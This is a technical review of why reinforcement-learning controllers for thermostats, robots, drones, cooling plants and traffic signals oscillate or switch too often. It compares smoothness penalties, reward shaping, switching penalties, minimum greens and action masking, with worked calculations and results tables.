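Suppose a room warms by 0.1°C a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. The thermostat turns the heater on below 20°C and off otherwise. A dead band is a range around the target in which the thermostat leaves the heater as it is.

| Thermostat | Time between switches | Heater starts per hour | Total temperature swing |
|---|---|---|---|
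| No dead band, checks every 10 seconds | 10 s | 180 | 0.02°C |
| No dead band, checks every minute | 1 min | 30 | 0.1°C |
| No dead band, continuous readings 2 minutes late | 4 min | 7.5 | 0.4°C |
| Dead band from 19.5 to 20.5°C, continuous readings | 10 min | 3 | 1.0°C |

If a thermostat reads the temperature continuously, the time between switches is b/v + 2d, where b is the width of the dead band, v is the rate at which the temperature changes and d is the delay. If b and d are both zero, the thermostat switches as fast as it can take readings. A longer delay makes it switch less often but widens the temperature swings.

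The sampling interval sets how fast a thermostat's heater chatters. A reward based only on closeness to 20°C would rank the first thermostat best, although its heater chatters fastest, at 180 starts an hour.

### Robots that need only two outputs

Most learning methods for robots choose each output from a bell-shaped distribution over its whole range. Seyde and colleagues instead allowed only the minimum or maximum value of each output, and used four learning methods to train controllers on simulated robots. These restricted controllers generally scored as well as the ordinary ones.

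The ordinary controllers also tended to choose extreme outputs, which suggests that the tasks rewarded such outputs. Six of the eight tasks did not penalize control effort. In a task that did, balancing a pole on a cart, the restricted controller swung the pole up and kept it upright but lost reward because it could not make small corrections.

Extreme outputs might have helped mainly by making the learners explore more widely. To test this, the researchers trained new controllers to copy an ordinary one, which left little need to explore. Copies limited to two outputs did about as well as unrestricted copies on every task except the walking humanoid. Two outputs are often enough for a high score, but switching between them would wear real motors and gears. The reward was the main cause of the extreme outputs here, since penalties on large or sudden outputs made the behaviour smoother.

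These penalties lowered a running robot's score on the original task. In tasks with rare rewards, ordinary controllers learned to avoid the penalty by doing almost nothing. The two-output controllers still solved those tasks because they could not reduce the penalty by taking smaller actions.

### Smoother motors on a drone

Mysore and colleagues reduced oscillation by changing how the network learns. Their method, CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the learner's usual objective J:

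J − λ_T‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

Here π(s) is the network's output in state s. The temporal penalty, weighted by λ_T, discourages changes in output between consecutive time steps. The spatial penalty, weighted by λ_S, discourages differences between the output in state sₜ and the output in s̄ₜ, a copy of sₜ with small random errors.

To measure smoothness, they split the motor commands into frequencies and calculated

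Sm = (2/(n·f_s)) Σ Mᵢfᵢ

where Mᵢ is the strength of the signal at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the sampling rate. Large, rapid changes raise the score, so lower is smoother.

They compared CAPS with Neuroflight, an earlier drone controller, and with a conventional PID controller. The CAPS figures are averages over ten trained networks, while the Neuroflight figures come from the best network its developers had trained.

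| Controller in real flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher, so some of the saving may come from less responsive flying. The PID result is better evidence that the oscillation was wasteful, because the PID controller tracked slightly better than Neuroflight while drawing about a third of the current. Mysore and colleagues also say that Neuroflight's oscillations could overheat the motors, though they report current, not temperature, for their flights.

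Neuroflight's designers had built smoothness into the reward, so an incomplete reward does not fully explain its oscillation. The controller also oscillated in simulation, where it scored 3.23 against 0.29 for the PID, so the move to real hardware did not create the problem. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained networks in simulation on tracking error alone, with and without CAPS. The networks trained with CAPS tracked about as well as the others and used much less motor power.

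Mysore and colleagues also built a toy problem without noise or complicated motion, in which the controller only had to output the remaining distance to a target. The ideal response is a straight line, which also gives the best tracking. The trained controllers instead jumped between large positive and negative outputs and kept overshooting. Neither sensor noise nor a bad optimum can explain this result, so the learning process must have caused it. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the oscillation developed early in training and that further training could not remove it.

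They also found that networks able to act much faster than the machine could respond seemed more prone to oscillate. The sampling interval may therefore contribute to the oscillation, but they did not isolate its effect by training the same drone controller at several rates.

Smoothing the outputs with a filter after training is risky, because the machine then responds to the network's commands differently than it did during training. On the toy problem, one common type of filter caused a complete loss of control.

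### Separating noise from the network's own oscillation

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the rate at which a controller's output changes into two parts:

da/dt = J·ds/dt + J·dε/dt

Here J is the network's sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in its input changes its output. The first part comes from real changes in the state s, and the second from sensor noise ε. Testing a controller without noise removes the second part.

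The researchers tested two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, first with clean readings and then with random errors of up to half a standard deviation. They trained the controllers with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a reward bonus for varied actions. The table gives smoothness scores with and without their method, CATS, and lower scores mean smoother control.

| Robot and learner | No smoothing, clean | No smoothing, noisy | CATS, clean | CATS, noisy |
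|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 1.16 | 1.94 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Hopper, SAC | 1.51 | 2.50 | 0.26 | 1.43 |
| Walker, PPO | 1.68 | 2.31 | 0.41 | 1.12 |
| Walker, SAC | 1.27 | 2.59 | 0.42 | 1.71 |

Without smoothing, the clean score was between half and three quarters of the score with sensor noise, so the noise made the oscillation worse but did not start it. Some of the clean score comes from the movement needed for walking, but CATS lowered that score by at least two thirds without reducing the average task score, so most of the movement it measured was unnecessary.

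CATS uses only the temporal penalty, which starts at zero and grows steadily during training. Ahn and colleagues prove that this penalty has an indirect effect against noise, which researchers had assumed it could not protect against. When two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls the output in each towards the output in that next state, which brings the two outputs closer together.

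They also trained a robot arm to reach a target, with no smoothness penalty in the reward. In simulation, PPO always got within 10 centimetres of the target and stayed there for a second. On the real arm it succeeded on only 8% of targets, because larger oscillations kept it from settling. CAPS succeeded on 50% and CATS on 72%. PPO had already been about 40 times less smooth than CATS in simulation, but its success rate there did not reflect this.

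Some oscillation appears only on hardware. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), several controllers that walked in simulation made a real four-legged robot rock forwards and backwards. In response, the researchers tested changes to the penalties on posture, body rotation and foot contact. Changing the reward can help with such a fault even if a difference between the simulator and the robot causes it, so a successful fix would not identify the cause.

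### How smoothing methods compare

Oscillation remains common in controllers trained without smoothing. *Athena-WBC* (2026) tested humanoid controllers on 4,319 movement clips. The version without smoothing had more high-frequency output than an existing controller on all but ten clips.

CAPS penalises a steady rise as much as a zigzag with steps of the same size. For example, the outputs 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and the outputs 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 receive the same temporal penalty. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the step from one output to the next, so it discourages the zigzag but not the steady rise. Controllers trained with it followed moving targets better than those trained with CAPS, and in *Athena-WBC* it suppressed rapid changes more consistently. Kwak and Hwang (2026),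 in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, combine a similar penalty with one that keeps each output close to a prediction from the previous state.

The timing of the penalty also matters. When Ahn and colleagues applied it at full strength from the start, SAC's average score on a four-legged robot fell from 3,656 to 2,572. When they increased it gradually, the score was 4,251. A learner may need to discover useful movements before a penalty discourages large ones.

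In *DAMPER*, Ko, Goo and Hong (2026) try to prevent smoothing from hurting performance on the main task. At each training update, they calculate the change that would improve task performance and the change that would smooth the outputs. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the smoothing change. If what remains is too weak to matter, they scale it up.

Their method reduced oscillation in all 12 combinations of task and learner, and in eight of them it was the smoothest method tested. But it lowered the task score in several walking tasks. The guarantee covers the learner's estimate of future reward over a single small update, and that estimate can be wrong. No current method removes the trade-off between smoothness and performance on every task.

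### Chillers, heat pumps and grid voltage

In cooling plants, the reward itself can favor rapid switching. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a plant with two chillers, only one of which needed to run at a time. The operator wanted to use both equally but switch between them only every few hours, since starting a chiller uses extra energy and causes wear.

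The reward included up to 30 points per five-minute step for sharing running time equally between the chillers, and at most 4 for low power use. A controller that ran one chiller for the first four hours would earn no sharing points for 48 steps and so miss up to 1,400 points. One learner, DMPO, instead switched the chillers on and off every five minutes.

Wong and colleagues also trained a pair of controllers. One decided which chillers to run, then handed control of the water temperature to the other for between five minutes and four hours. This pair ran each chiller for hours at a time and used 10% less energy than DMPO, but it earned less reward, so the reward favoured the worse behaviour. The researchers had tried penalising frequent switching, but the agents then learned nothing useful. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes real cooling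 plants where a separate high-level rule likewise handled the slow decisions.

A heat pump experiment is harder to interpret. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) trained PPO and SAC on the same reward, which penalised discomfort, electricity cost and compressor starts. They priced each start at €0.0133 by dividing a €2,000 replacement cost by 150,000 starts. They tested the controllers, which acted every 15 minutes, in a detailed building simulator.

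| Controller | Starts per day, coldest period | Starts per day, typical period |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| PPO | 4.29 | 2.64 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that SAC naturally favours smooth control. Both learners had the same reward and sampling interval, so neither factor alone can explain the difference. But in Ahn and colleagues' tests without smoothing, PPO was smoother than SAC on four of five tasks.

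It is also unclear which controller did better on the shared reward. The built-in controller's reported energy use, about 3.5 kilowatt-hours for two weeks of winter heating, is far too low for a house and is probably a figure per square metre. If the reported costs are also per square metre, heating a 100-square-metre house in the coldest period would cost about €38 more with SAC than with PPO. Each euro counts as one point in the reward, and the penalties for PPO's extra discomfort and starts add up to only about 7 points. PPO's cycling policy would then be closer to optimal under the reward, and SAC would be the weaker optimiser.

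SAC's count of zero starts also depends on a generous definition of running. The heat pump counted as running at anything above 0.1% of capacity, and SAC sometimes ran it at less than 1%. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold of 10 to 20%, the lowest stable output of a real machine, would be a stricter test. Some of SAC's continuous running might then count as stops and starts.

The evidence from power grids shows a problem with the reward, but not oscillation. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (2022) describes learned controllers that manage voltage on simulated networks. They earned more reward than the standard control rules, but voltages still went outside their limits. The paper attributes this to a conflict between reducing energy losses and keeping voltages close to their targets.

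### Controllers in real buildings

Measurements from real buildings are scarce. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that only 11% of the learned controllers it covered had been tried in real buildings. In some trials, the learned controller does not operate the equipment. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, ran a controller with a reward that penalises valve movement for 104 hotel cooling units, but the system logged its commands without carrying them out. They chose not to reward energy use below a target, because a controller could earn that reward by keeping the valve closed while the room overheated.

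Learned controllers do not always oscillate. The one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) moved from simulation to a real home without further training. It kept the heat pump's supply temperature fairly stable at around 34°C, though the living room valve moved more than the others.

A slow decision interval also limits flickering. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested a learned controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller chose a thermostat setting once an hour, in half-degree steps, so it could change the setting at most 24 times a day. The heat pump's own controls ran the compressor.

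The learned controller's main fault was keeping the house too cold. It used 21% less energy than the ordinary thermostat after adjusting for outdoor temperature, but only 8% less after also adjusting for the lower indoor temperature. The occupants reported discomfort three times.

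## Trials of a changed reward: shaping and switching penalties

A designer whose controller flickers can add a term to its reward. Some terms make learning easier without changing which behaviour earns the most reward, while others change which behaviour is best. The designer can use a theorem from 1999 to tell the two kinds apart before training, and so work out whether a new term could stop a signal from switching too often.

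### Shaping that keeps the same best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward terms built from a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number. When the controller moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. At a traffic signal, Φ could be minus the number of queued vehicles, so the controller would receive extra reward as soon as a queue shrank.

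The proof is easiest to see by adding up the extra reward over three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the total after T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal.

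Subtracting Φ(s) is essential. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates that, with such a one-sided reward in a small grid, a robot could collect up to about 2 points by shuttling for ever between two neighbouring squares. With the full shaping term, it would collect the same total whether it shuttled or went to the goal. Lee and colleagues' delay reward has the same one-sided form.

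Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers only a potential that stays fixed during training. The guarantee can also fail when a simulation stops at a set time, because γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total. With γ = 0.99 and 200 decisions, as in Mundane and colleagues' runs, 13% of the final potential would remain, which could slightly favour policies that end the run with short queues.

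The theorem implies that no potential can remove flickering if the reward makes it optimal, as a reward based on a waiting clock that restarts might. A potential also cannot break an exact tie, such as the one between a signal that rests on an empty road and one that keeps changing, because it adds the same amount to both returns. Shaping can help only when the flickering comes from errors in learning.

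### Why a switching penalty is different

A switching penalty subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward at each change of phase. Suppose a junction is empty at night and north–south has the green. One controller holds that green for a minute. Another changes to east–west and back, ending the minute with the same phase and empty roads. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to both controllers' rewards because they start and finish in the same states. The switching penalty subtracts nothing from the first controller's reward and 2c from the second's (slightly less after discounting), so it cannot be potential-based, whatever the discount factor.

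Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition not based on a potential can make the learner prefer a policy that is suboptimal under the original reward, unless the designer knows more about the task. Designers add a switching penalty to cause such a change, because they believe the original reward undervalues a steady signal, but the size of c therefore matters.

### How large the penalty should be

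An obvious starting point for setting a switching penalty is the delay that each signal change causes. At the invented junction, a change stops all movement for 4 seconds, when 2 queued vehicles could have left. If both then wait through a 24-second red, the change adds 48 vehicle-seconds of waiting.

However, a reward based on queues or delay already includes this loss, because the two vehicles stay in the queue. A penalty for lost time would count it twice. It makes more sense for c to cover harms that the rest of the reward omits, such as extra fuel, a higher risk of collision or wear on equipment.

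A short calculation shows how c changes the best signal timing. With a cycle of C seconds, the average total queue at this junction is C/12 + 4/3 + 16/(3C) vehicles, and there are two changes per cycle. If c is in vehicle-seconds, the average cost per second is

C/12 + 4/3 + 16/(3C) + 2c/C

This is lowest at C = √(64 + 24c), but the cycle must last at least 40 seconds to keep up with traffic.

| Penalty per change (vehicle-seconds) | Best cycle | Average wait |
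|---|---|---|
| 0 to 64 | 40 s | 12 s |
| 100 | 50 s | 14 s |
| 147 | 60 s | 16 s |
| 597 | 120 s | 28 s |

A penalty below 64 would not change the best cycle here, although it would still discourage pointless switching on an empty road. A larger penalty lengthens the cycle and makes vehicles wait longer. With random arrivals, a somewhat longer cycle would provide useful spare capacity, but a far-sighted queue reward should already account for this without the penalty.

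The calculation ignores discounting, and discounting makes large penalties more dangerous. Suppose the controller loses 1 point per queued vehicle at each 5-second step, and the queue on the green approach has just cleared. At γ = 0.8, changing the signal can gain at most 27.5 points of discounted reward, even if the queue at the red light is endless, so with any larger penalty the best policy is never to change. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 14,800 points. A penalty that only lengthens the cycle for a far-sighted controller can therefore stop a short-sighted one from ever serving the red approach.

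### The six-term reward in *IntelliLight*

The best-known signal reward with a switching penalty is the one in *IntelliLight*, from 2018:

r = −0.25ΣL − 0.25ΣD − 0.25ΣW − 5C + N + T

L is the queue on each incoming lane, D is the lane's delay (the fraction by which its traffic speed falls below the speed limit), and W is the waiting time of its vehicles. C is 1 if the phase changed and 0 otherwise. N is the number of vehicles that passed through since the last action, and T is the total time, in minutes, those vehicles spent on the approach.

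The switching penalty of 5 equals the queue penalty for 20 vehicles over one step, or 100 vehicle-seconds. At the invented junction, it would lengthen the best undiscounted cycle from 40 seconds to 50 if queue length were the only other term. But *IntelliLight* used a discount factor of 0.8, and under the same condition a switching penalty of about 7 would then make the signal hold one phase for ever. The chosen value is not far below this limit. The full reward makes such a hold less likely, because W grows while cars stand at a red light and N rewards the controller for releasing them.

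The experiments in *IntelliLight* removed parts of the network design but kept the switching penalty. They therefore show how well the whole controller performed, but not whether the penalty reduced flickering.

### Penalties that mainly sped up learning

Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2024), in *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles*, trained a controller with and without its penalties. They simulated a main road crossing a side street at about 95% of capacity. The controller chose a phase every 3 seconds, and each change took 4 seconds.

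The basic reward was minus the average delay. The modified reward also subtracted a large number if the controller ended a green while that movement's queue was still above a threshold, and another if a side-street queue grew too long. Training converged much faster with these penalties, but the final network weights barely changed.

This result does not follow from the theorem, because the penalties are not potential-based. A likely explanation is that a good policy rarely incurs them. Ending a green before the queue clears wastes time, which a delay reward with γ = 0.99 already discourages. With that reward alone, however, the learner has to discover the harm from later delays, whereas the penalty is immediate. The controller also had minimum and maximum green times, which limited flickering and starvation in both versions.

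Kwesiga and colleagues used the same two penalties for a second controller, which took over whenever a bus approached. Its basic reward was the negative of the bus's delay, which left out other vehicles. Adding the side-street penalty could therefore change the best policy considerably. This made the penalty an essential part of the objective, though the same kind of term can serve as a learning aid in another reward. The researchers chose its size to balance bus travel time against side-street delay. Bus journeys became about 21% faster, with little effect on other traffic.

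### A switching penalty of 0.1

Singh, Subitha and Kavitha (2026), in *Beyond static snapshots*, report that a controller with a switching penalty made 23.4% fewer phase changes than CoLight, an earlier system in which neighbouring junctions share information. Their controller's reward subtracts 0.4 times the total queue, 0.3 times the total waiting time and 0.1 for a phase change. It adds 0.2 times the entropy of the queues, which is highest when all lanes have equal queues.

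Singh and colleagues credit the penalty, but the two systems also differ in other ways, including the new controller's memory of recent traffic, which can help it keep a green for vehicles that are about to arrive. An experiment removed this memory, the information sharing, the entropy term and another part of the network in turn, but not the switching penalty.

The penalty also looks too small to have caused the difference. If queues and waiting times enter the formula as plain vehicles and seconds, a phase change lowers the reward only a quarter as much as one vehicle queued for a full step. Such a penalty would matter little unless the choices were otherwise almost equal. However, the program may have rescaled the other terms. For eight lanes, the entropy term can add at most about 0.4 points, yet removing it raised the variance of the queues from 2.3 to 15.7, which would be surprising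 if one queued vehicle also counted for 0.4 points.

The researchers chose the weights through a coarse search on one network and used them on all four. They left a full test of other weights to future work.

### What steadier signals cost

Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tested different weightings of a five-term reward on a simulated four-way junction. Three terms cover queues, waiting time and emergency vehicles, and the other two concern switching. A smoothness term penalises differences between the movements favoured at consecutive decisions, and a consistency term penalises departures from an expected order of phases. Both switching terms also act directly on the network during training, much like the smoothness penalties for drones and robots.

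| Weighting | Consistency score | Average wait (s) | Longest wait (s) | Vehicles served per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms equal | 0.42 | 71.9 | 176 | 10.0 |
| Queues emphasised | 0.34 | 73.2 | 142 | 10.4 |
| Waiting time emphasised | 0.36 | 74.2 | 117 | 9.5 |
| Switching terms emphasised | 0.48 | 82.6 | 149 | 8.5 |
| Switching terms only | 0.59 | 92.3 | 191 | 6.0 |

The longest wait here is averaged over the four approaches. Compared with equal weights, emphasising the switching terms raised the average wait by 15% and cut the number of vehicles served by 16%. Using only the switching terms cut the number served by 40%. These losses are much larger than any gain in capacity from avoiding lost time, so at this junction the controller was steadier than traffic flow alone would justify.

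The consistency score, though, measures whether a signal follows the expected order, not how often it changes. A fixed-time signal always followed that order and scored a perfect 1.00, but it also had the highest phase-change score, 0.50. The full *SIGMA* controller, which was designed for smooth switching, changed more than a deep Q-network, scoring 0.47 against 0.38. It also had shorter average waits, at 77.5 seconds against 86.3, so the extra changes may have been useful.

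This comparison cannot show what the smoothness term did, because Payra and colleagues describe the deep Q-network as using the same reward structure but elsewhere say that it had no explicit control on smoothness. Comparing the phase-change scores for each set of weights would be a more direct test, but they do not give those scores.

### Combined rewards in a city-wide contest

Some designers base the reward on a sum of congestion measures and limit switching with a separate rule. *DQN Control Solution for KDD Cup 2021 City Brain Challenge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that came eighth in a contest to control traffic signals in a simulated city. Each phase change brought 5 seconds of red in all directions. The entry's basic control scheme normally let the network choose a new phase only after 20 or 30 seconds of green, so the reward needed no switching penalty.

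They found that a reward based on delay plus queue length worked better than one based on either alone. They also tried a pressure version, which subtracts delay and queues on incoming lanes and adds back half of those on outgoing lanes. As printed, this formula rewards the controller for congestion on the roads beyond the junction. Their final reward, Twin-DQ, instead penalises changes in congestion on those roads.

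The contest stopped each test when a measure of delay reached 1.40, and the score was the number of vehicles served by then. On one set of traffic data, the three rewards gave these scores:

| Reward | Decide after 30 s of green | Also when the green queue is empty | Also when exits are congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and queue | 46,619 | 48,201 | 48,201 |
| Pressure version | 47,747 | 48,201 | 48,201 |
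| Twin-DQ | 47,747 | 48,201 | 48,590 |

Allowing a decision when the green queue was empty raised the score of the delay-and-queue reward by 3.4%. Changing the reward while keeping the original timing rule raised the score by 2.4%. With the middle timing rule, all three rewards had the same score. The contest measured delay only every 20 seconds, which probably explains the repeated scores and may hide small differences. Even so, the timing rule affected the score at least as much as the choice of reward.

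### A hurdle for language models

Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OracleTSC*, trained language models to choose signal phases and explain their choices. The basic reward was the reduction in the average queue since the last decision, 10 seconds earlier. They subtracted a constant, which they call a hurdle, so that only a large enough reduction counted as a success. The model also earned a bonus for choosing the same phase in most of eight answers to the same traffic situation, but only if the queue reduction exceeded the hurdle.

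| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | Average travel time (s) | Average queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 594.9 | 138.6 |
| Queue reduction | 391.1 | 117.0 |
| Queue reduction with a hurdle of 2 | 174.8 | 56.9 |
| Queue reduction with the agreement bonus | 204.0 | 71.1 |
| Both, with a hurdle of 3 | 146.9 | 45.5 |

The hurdle more than halved travel time without changing the best policy, because it lowers the reward by the same amount whether the signal changes or holds. In the terms of the 1999 theorem, it is shaping with the constant potential Φ = H/(1 − γ), where H is the hurdle, because γΦ − Φ = −H.

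The improvement must therefore come from learning. Jacob and colleagues trained with PPO, which estimates the expected reward poorly early in training. As a result, PPO may reinforce any choice that slightly shortens the queue. The hurdle turns those small gains into losses. The researchers liken the hurdle to a baseline, which policy-gradient methods commonly use to reduce noise.

Their training also treats each decision separately, so a phase gets credit only for the next 10 seconds of traffic. A 5-second yellow leaves a change only 5 seconds to show a benefit. At the invented junction's flows, changing after the green queue has cleared would let 2.5 vehicles through, compared with 2 for holding. Such a small difference is easy to miss, which may help explain why training without the hurdle produced what the researchers call idle strategies. Specialised controllers had average travel times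 of 104 to 117 seconds at the same junction without a hurdle, so the remedy may matter mainly for language models trained in this way.

### Which trials measured switching

| Trial | Term added to the reward | Compared with a version without it? | Measure of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IntelliLight* | 5 points per change | No | None |
| Kwesiga and colleagues | Penalty for leaving a queue | Yes | None; delay and bus travel time |
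| Singh and colleagues | 0.1 points per change | No | Changes relative to CoLight |
| Payra and colleagues | Smoothness and consistency | No, but they varied the weights | Phase-change and consistency scores |
| Chen and colleagues | Combined congestion measures | Yes | None; vehicles served and delay |
| Jacob and colleagues | Hurdle | Yes | None; travel time, queues, delay and throughput |

None of these trials reports how many signal changes a controller made with and without a switching penalty while everything else stayed the same. The experiment would be easy to run, since a simulator can record every change. Without it, the argument that penalties reduce flickering in signals is based mostly on calculation.

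### The case against hand-set weights

Critics object that a penalty is one more number to guess, and that a bad guess can do more harm than the flickering. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naive reward terms can conflict with the desired behaviour and cause erratic performance unless designers tune them well. In Wong and colleagues' cooling plant, agents penalised for frequent switching learned nothing useful.

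The results also suggest that travel time is sensitive to small changes in the hurdle. For the smallest language model, raising the hurdle from 3.5 to 3.7 cut travel time from 498 seconds to 204. Differences between training runs may account for part of this drop, in which case a designer would need many runs to find a good setting.

Payra and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights produces only a small change in the trained policy. However, the proof assumes accurate value estimates and a training objective with a well-behaved peak, and deep networks guarantee neither. The best policy can also change abruptly, as it does at the invented junction when the penalty passes 27.5 points at γ = 0.8.

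A penalty can also make a signal slow to respond, and whether a given penalty is sensible depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose one car waits at a red light and the other road is empty. With a queue reward of −1 per car per step and γ = 0.8, leaving the car there forever loses only 5 points after discounting. If the penalty for a change is 20 points, the controller will leave the car there, and at least five cars must be waiting before a change can raise the total discounted reward. With γ = 0.99, holding one car forever would lose 100 points, so the controller would change at once.

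The best argument for a penalty is that switching can have real effects, such as burning fuel or wearing out parts, that belong in the objective. Leaving them out of the reward gives them a weight of zero, which is usually worse than including a penalty. Ahmed and colleagues avoided guessing the weight by basing their penalty for compressor starts on replacement cost. A traffic engineer could similarly decide how much extra waiting is acceptable to avoid one signal change. At the invented junction, accepting 90 vehicle-seconds would give a cycle of about 47 seconds. Others can check and dispute a penalty defined this way, but it works only if the learner looks far enough ahead to weigh it against the waiting that a longer green causes.

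## Trials of fixed limits: minimum greens, masked actions and constrained training

Designers can restrict what the controller does instead of adding a switching penalty to the reward. They can set timing rules that the signal always follows, such as a minimum green time, remove forbidden choices from the network's output (action masking), or train the controller to keep the average of a measured quantity below a set limit (constrained training).

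### Timing rules

The most common rules set a minimum and a maximum green time. Alsaqabi capped greens at 60 seconds, which probably limited the delay caused by the throughput-only reward. If that controller always chose the longest green, a 120-second maximum would have raised its average delay from about 73 seconds to 141.

A minimum green prevents harmful flickering only if it is long enough for the traffic. At the invented junction with two approaches, each change wastes 4 seconds, and queued vehicles leave at 1,800 an hour while either light is green. If every green lasts g seconds, the junction can pass 1,800g/(g + 4) vehicles an hour. It receives 1,440, so g must be at least 16 seconds.

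The controller there decides every 5 seconds, and changing the signal takes up the first 4 seconds of that interval, so a green can last only 1, 6, 11 or 16 seconds, and so on. The table shows what happens if the controller always changes the signal as soon as the minimum green allows.

| Minimum green | Actual green | Vehicles it can pass per hour | Effect on the queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 s | 360 | Grow by 1,080 an hour |
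| 5 s | 6 s | 1,080 | Grow by 360 an hour |
| 10 s | 11 s | 1,320 | Grow by 120 an hour |
| 15 s | 16 s | 1,440 | Just hold |
| 20 s | 21 s | 1,512 | Clear, with 72 to spare |

A 5-second minimum green only prevents the controller from changing the signal at two decisions in a row. The rule that serves the longer queue already gives 6-second greens when queues are long, so this minimum would not stop queues from growing under that rule. Mundane and colleagues nevertheless combined a 5-second minimum with 5-second decisions. *IG-RL* (2020) combines a 5-second minimum with a 5-second yellow, so a controller that changed at every opportunity would show yellow half the time.

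No single minimum suits all traffic. The same formula gives 6 seconds at 1,080 vehicles an hour and 36 seconds at 1,620.

A minimum green also does not prevent starvation, because a light that stays green forever satisfies it. Preventing starvation requires a maximum red. At a junction with two phases, a maximum green is enough to limit the red. If the green lasts at most 50 seconds, the other road waits at most 58 seconds, including both signal changes. With more phases and a free choice of order, the controller could obey the maximum green while alternating between two phases and never serving a third.

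A fixed phase order closes that gap if every phase has a maximum green. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) warns that without a maximum green, a controller that can only keep the current phase or move to the next may extend some movements far too long and neglect others.

### Masking unavailable phases

A mask builds a timing rule into the controller's choice of action. Usaid, Silaych and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control*, define the phases available at decision t as

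Aₜ = {qₜ} if τₜ < g_min, and all phases otherwise

where qₜ is the current phase, τₜ is how long it has been green and g_min is the minimum green. The network gives every phase a score, and the mask replaces the scores of unavailable phases with minus infinity before the program turns scores into probabilities. Those phases then have a probability of zero. Usaid and colleagues have not yet trained this controller.

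Masking also changes what the network learns. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, which could be four phases. All four start with equal scores, the controller picks the first, and the return is 1. The table shows the direction in which training then moves each score.

| | Phase 1 (chosen) | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
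|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Phase 3 masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Phase 3 keeps its score, so the network does not learn to avoid it just because it was unavailable. During a minimum green, only the current phase is available, so its probability is 1 and the policy gradient is zero. The policy therefore learns only from steps where more than one phase is available.

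Without a mask, the controller can request a forbidden change, which then has no effect. The controller must therefore learn when a request will change the signal and when it will do nothing. *IG-RL* addresses this by replacing the requested action in the stored experience with the one the signal actually carried out.

A designer could also penalise forbidden requests, but this can discourage permitted ones too. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that learning to avoid an action where it is invalid can also make it less likely where it is valid, because both situations share the network's weights. A signal controller might learn not to request changes at all, leaving the other road on red. The effect is probably weaker at a signal than in the games they tested, because their proof concerns situations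 the learner has not yet reached, and a signal gets past its minimum green many times an hour.

A controller trained with a mask still needs the mask when deployed. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, agents trained with a mask scored 40 on every map with it, but between 17 and 34 when it was removed after training.

### A signal that changed its mind

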